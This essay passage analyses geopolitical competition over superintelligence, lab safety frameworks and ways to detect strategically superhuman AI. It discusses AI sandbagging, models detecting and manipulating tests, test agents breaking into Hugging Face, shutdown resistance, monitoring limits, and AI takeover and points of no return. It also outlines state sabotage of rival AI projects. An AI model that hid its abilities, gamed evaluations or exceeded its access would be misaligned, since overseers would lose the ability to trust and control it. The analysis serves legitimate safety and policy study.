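Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states already have a way to stop one another from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, no state makes a dangerous bid for superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

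A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and later resort to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues believe such attacks are hard to prevent. Burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

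They don't expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own, so they want governments to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary commercial services. In the future, an AI inspector might report whether a project broke the rules without revealing its secrets.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable but a dangerous training run may look like any other. Rivals would have to decide when a project had become intolerable, and Rendall and colleagues stress that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. Rivals could start an unnecessary war by acting too early, but if they waited too long, a superintelligent AI might already have been trained and copied to other sites.

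Sabotage may also do no more than delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran rebuilt them and went on to enrich more uranium. A short delay could be worthwhile if governments used the time to negotiate, but the sabotaged state would have a reason to hide its next attempt, and hiding it will get easier as AI needs less hardware for the same result.

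*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise emphasises resilience and advises the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race. A country that could keep its power stations and hospitals running through a cyberattack would have less reason to attack first. But neither resilience nor good intentions would do much against a rival that was really about to gain a decisive advantage. MAIM at least addresses that case, although the threat might fail when a government most needed it.

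### The risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States races to build superintelligence, it might lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of what it built. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks but not the third, because bombs do not pursue goals of their own.

A race makes loss of control more likely because safety research takes time. Each side may also consider the other's victory worse than a substantial risk of disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a large American lead would make loss of control less likely, because the United States could use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that China would let the United States get that far ahead and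 that the American government would use its lead this way.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does. In the model, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both sides sabotage each other. The possibility of wonder weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes things worse.

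Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, show that a pause could be in each country's own interest if the danger is great enough. A simplified example shows why. Suppose two equal rivals would each have a 50 per cent chance of winning safely if both paused to work on safety. If one country raced alone, its chance of winning would rise to 80 per cent, but there would be a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe first. Count a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*:

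value of pausing = 0.5

value of racing = 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × *C* = 0.68 − 0.15*C*

Racing is better only if *C* is less than 1.2. A government that thought a catastrophe was at least twice as bad as victory was good would therefore pause, as long as it trusted its rival to pause too. If the rival is already racing, pausing alone does less good because most of the danger remains.

In the full model, rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. They are less tempted if neither is sure that anyone can build superintelligence, or if winning brings a smaller advantage. Governments would therefore have a reason to slow down if Fearon could convince them that nuclear weapons would protect them even if they came second.

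### How far ahead is the United States?

China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in what China publicly says and does. They cite research suggesting that most talk of a race comes from people and organisations in the United States, some of whom may benefit from it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. China could still change course if it became convinced that the Americans were racing.

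The United States has far more computing power than China or Europe. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) puts the US share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) says that Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders.

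Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). This comparison overstates the national gap if China spreads its chips over more sites than the United States does, but the size of a single site still matters because training a very large model is easier when the chips are close together. China has plenty of electricity. Its main problem is that Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia.

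Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading ones, and the best open models are Chinese. A shortage of chips would matter more once AI did most of the research or ran large parts of an army, because a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power could run only about a fifth as many copies of an equally efficient model.

Some analysts would measure the AI race by how widely each country uses AI rather than by who has the best models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon to spread AI through the economy, which would continue after the first AGI. On this view, a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead if more of its firms and government departments used them. That seems right if progress remains gradual. In an intelligence explosion, however, a few months' lead at the frontier could matter more than years of wider adoption.

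### What analysts expected in 2026

CNAS argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost. It recommends that the United States discuss AGI with China, which became easier after the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up talks on AI. It also advises Washington to plan how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. This advice could make cooperation harder, since Chinese officials who read it may doubt that the United States is sincere about the talks.

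The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, reports predictions by more than 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Forty-six per cent expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, while 54 per cent expected this ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10 per cent answered near the middle of the scale. The experts agreed much more about regulation. More than 80 per cent rated the coherence of future AI governance below 50 out of 100, and the average score was 32.

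The survey asked who would be able to build advanced AI, not who would dominate. Two or three equally matched builders might keep one another in check, while one builder among several dozen could be far ahead of the rest. The answers about possible shocks are more useful. Fifty-three per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI in fewer hands, and more than 60 per cent expected the same if a government nationalised a leading AI company. Many experts evidently expect governments to tighten their control of AI in a crisis.

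RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* recommends preparing for several futures at once (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). It compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a worldwide halt, and acceleration with little restraint. Which is best depends partly on whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether countries can agree to hold back, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. Because nobody knows the answers, RAND advises a "Freedom of Action" strategy of spending money now to keep options open. The strategy would fund tools to monitor AI development and verify agreements, emergency plans, and security agencies' ability to use AI.

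Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy looks more like acceleration. Keeping every option open may also become impossible, because if a government builds a huge computing lead so that it can dominate later, persuading China to join a halt becomes harder.

### AI companies as powers

Private companies build the most advanced AI, so a government that wants a strategic advantage from it may have to get that advantage from a company. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies also understand their models better than officials do. They could cut off a weak country that taxed them too heavily, and with superintelligence they might be able to seize power themselves.

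AI companies are still vulnerable to the state in which they operate. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not offer again until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal website Lawfare, argues that the government now effectively licenses advanced models, although the president's executive order says it does not require licences.

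Anthropic's compliance shows that a government can quickly take a product off the market. Making a company do useful work is harder, as the Pentagon had already found in a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Segal, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran. Officials can punish a company they depend on, but doing so may damage their own operations.

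In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them. This was a harder test, because the government could not take back knowledge the companies already had. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

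In the twentieth century, a government agency would probably have discovered such weaknesses in codes and decided whom to tell. This time, two companies found them first, and the US government depended on the companies to report them. Other countries may soon make similar discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, the United States has limited time to replace its vulnerable codes before a rival's AI finds the same weaknesses.

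## How could anyone tell that the line is near, and what could be done?

Anthropic and OpenAI could warn the government about weaknesses in cryptography because other experts can check such a finding. Checking whether an AI had become strategically superhuman would be harder.

A model's strategic skill depends on its setting. A developer usually tests a model before release, but a customer may later give it a budget and a staff, and the developer may never hear about it. The skill also takes years to show. If researchers began testing a model's two-year plans today, its developer would probably replace it several times before the results came in.

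An AI might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this sandbagging, which means performing very differently in a safety test than under real conditions. Sandbagging is a particular problem when testing strategic ability, because knowing when to look weak is a strategic skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, partly because better software can get more out of the same model. A low score on a strategic test would therefore be weak evidence of safety, though a high score would be a clear warning.

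### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to worry about is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could be years before any AI visibly holds power. In one of his examples, a superhuman agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and other developers are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AIs earn so much money that political opposition stops anyone from slowing development. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but factions have used it to make politics so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously.

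In all three examples, the chance to act disappears while no strategically superhuman agent is at large. The confined agent has no situated power yet, and the other two examples could happen without such an agent. An alarm set at Weinstein-Raun's threshold might therefore go off too late.

The date also depends on who is acting. An employee may lose the chance to change a training run long before a parliament loses the power to ban it. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. For the battery founder, the point of no return could be the day when the last person who knows how to negotiate with lithium suppliers retires. The company might stay profitable for years, and she wouldn't discover that she had lost control until she tried to overrule the AI.

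### What the AI companies track

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to add when a model has those abilities. The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no threshold for strategic skill as such.

| Company | What has its own threshold | Persuasion or manipulation | Closest thing to strategic skill |
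|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Dropped in 2025; back in a separate document in 2026, without levels | An AI that outperforms leading experts on complex projects and gains resources against active resistance |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | No threshold | An AI that people rely on heavily, with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge |
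| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, AI research, stealth | Exploratory threshold since 2025 | An AI stealthy and aware enough that it might undermine human control |

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework. It dropped it in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

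Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objected to dropping persuasion entirely. It also criticised defending only against dangers that somebody can describe in detail. That criticism applies especially well to strategy, since a good strategist often wins with moves the other side did not foresee.

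OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk from strategic skill probably isn't measurable enough to qualify. It could meet the last condition even if the harm took years, because passing a point of no return is impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies two related abilities, carrying out long plans without human direction and surviving independently while acquiring resources, but has not set thresholds for them.

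In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation again, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring makes sense for a propaganda campaign with thousands of fake accounts, which leaves traces that a monitor can find, but it is less convincing for an AI that spends a year winning the confidence of one minister.

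In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. A representative said the company had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the method that Google DeepMind (2026) later described, researchers randomly assign people to an AI with explicit instructions to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or no AI. They then measure how people's attitudes change and what people do. They also distinguish how well a model manipulates from how readily it tries.

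Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classifies manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model against other people. If a model won over a company's board for its own purposes, that would count as misalignment. Google's thresholds for misalignment cover stealth, the model's awareness of its situation and AI research, but not persuasion.

Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion, although it says a safety argument would likely include evidence that models are not inclined to manipulate users. Its threshold for misaligned AI is the most similar to Weinstein-Raun's idea, because it depends on how much people rely on an AI and what the AI can access. An AI of moderate ability could cross it if it had access to enough sensitive systems. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power, but for now the company measures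 only AI research. An AI that changed the balance through better diplomacy would not meet this threshold.

The lack of a strategic threshold matters because thresholds change what companies do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, then required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. If OpenAI had instead discovered that Astra was brilliant at building coalitions, no comparable rule would have applied. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

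Even if a strategic threshold existed, a company would have to judge whether its own best product had crossed it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the newsletter site Substack, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### A better test

A better test would give an AI agent and a team of experienced people the same money, legal powers and freedom to hire, and have each build a real business. The human team should have good AI tools, including the model being tested, because the best human groups will use them. If the agent alone did better than this team, the people would no longer be adding anything.

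The suppliers, customers and competitors should be real people with their own money at stake. The test should last at least two years, and the organisers could disrupt each side's plan without warning, for instance by cutting off a supplier, to see who recovers. They should record profits, whether employees stayed, and whether partners wanted to work with the company again. Politics and diplomacy would need similar tests, since an AI might do much better or worse there than in business.

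A small test could not reliably distinguish skill from luck. Suppose half of the human teams succeed. If the AI's true success rate is 80 per cent, the organisers need about 40 companies on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If its rate is 60 per cent, they need nearly 400 on each side. At $500,000 per company, the smaller test would cost about $40 million and the larger one almost $400 million. The smaller sum is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

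The bigger difficulty is that a realistic test gives the agent money, contacts and practice with real people, which may be what it lacks. The organisers could cap its spending and approve each contract, but these precautions would make the test less realistic. The results would also describe a two-year-old model.

Companies that already take advice from AI could get an earlier sign. They could let a human team overrule the AI in a randomly chosen set of decisions, follow the AI's recommendations in the rest, and compare the results. If the results were consistently worse when the team could overrule the AI, even in choosing partners and long-term investments, the AI would probably be close to the line in that company's situation.

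### Giving AI compatible goals

Weinstein-Raun's two safeguards are compatible goals and enforced limits. An AI that wanted roughly what people want could be a superhuman strategist without threatening them, but its developers would need to know that it had such goals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Strategic skill makes it harder still, because an AI, unlike an aeroplane, could behave better when it notices that it is being inspected.

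Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a plan that depends heavily on AIs having compatible goals. It argues that people who don't defer to AI will find it increasingly hard to compete, and that controlling sufficiently capable systems will become infeasible. People might then let AIs manage the risks of AI almost entirely, including the strategic decisions. The paper recommends deferring only to AIs that are slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy, and that are not scheming against people. The plan could therefore put AI in charge at about the capability level where Weinstein-Raun expects the danger to begin, and a mistake about the AI's goals would be very hard to correct.

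### Limiting access and money

Developers already limit what their models can access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation of its research systems after its test agents broke into Hugging Face, as well as monitoring that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

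These measures suit hacking, where a single action can break a clear rule. A strategic plan could consist of several hundred emails and contracts, all of them permitted. A supervisor could notice the plan only by looking for a pattern over months and understanding where it was leading.

Limits on money have to cover all copies of an agent together. If each copy could hold $10,000, a million copies working towards the same goal would have $10 billion, as much as Gooen's superhuman strategist. Owners could also forbid an agent to hire people, sign contracts or choose its own auditors. But an agent that can't do any of this is not much use as a chief executive, so companies would be under pressure to relax the rules, especially if a competitor had already done so.

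### Keeping human groups ahead

People could also try to improve their own strategic ability fast enough to stay ahead of AI. For example, better forecasts could help a cabinet notice a failing policy earlier, and AI tools could help a large coalition find terms that all its members accept. Developers could design tools that support a group's decisions and don't pursue goals of their own. This might reduce the risk that efforts to help human strategists also produce a dangerous AI strategist.

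The main objection, which Weinstein-Raun raised in the discussion of *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, is that AI systems could use most of the same aids. An AI agent can read the same forecasts as the cabinet, for instance. His two exceptions, brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement, are unlikely to help in time if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years. For example, a genetically enhanced child born in 2027 would not turn 20 until 2047.

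Some advantages are harder to copy because they depend on law and trust rather than technique. People can vote, hold office and inspect a company's accounts under a court order. A government can also share secrets with its officials that it keeps from its AI systems. Human groups could stay ahead for longer by using these powers well, but only if they don't give them to AI for convenience. Even a temporary lead would be useful if people spent the time learning how to check an AI's goals.

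### Could a wiser AI ask for a pause?

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026) proposes deliberately making AI better at strategy. A strategically competent AI might realise that recursive self-improvement was too dangerous because it was not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to handle the results. It might then persuade people to pause AI development, or help them do so. The proposal is meant for people who are fairly confident about the goals of near-human-level AI but worried about what comes afterwards.

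Its author admits that the effort could backfire if the near-human-level AIs are not aligned. The danger is serious because the skill that lets an AI organise an international pause would also let it organise a takeover. One commenter agreed that strategic competence was a prerequisite but warned that it would make a moderately misaligned AI more dangerous. The commenter was unsure which path was riskier and expected strategic competence to improve regardless. If so, what matters is whether developers can improve an AI's judgement about risk faster than its ability to achieve its goals.

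An AI might also not want a pause. Another commenter guessed that it could improve itself a lot while staying reasonably safe from its own point of view. Developers could also train an AI to stop protesting and continue its research. Advising a pause may not require much strategic skill, since an AI could recommend caution simply because experts disagree so widely about the danger. Persuading rival companies and governments to follow that advice would be much harder.

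Companies have shown some willingness to slow down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also supports international work on deciding when development should slow or stop. But competition makes a longer pause difficult. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model as needed, but only while it believes that lead is significant. An AI that recommended a pause would therefore have to convince Anthropic's competitors too, and the more persuasive it was, the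 more important it would be to know why it wanted one.
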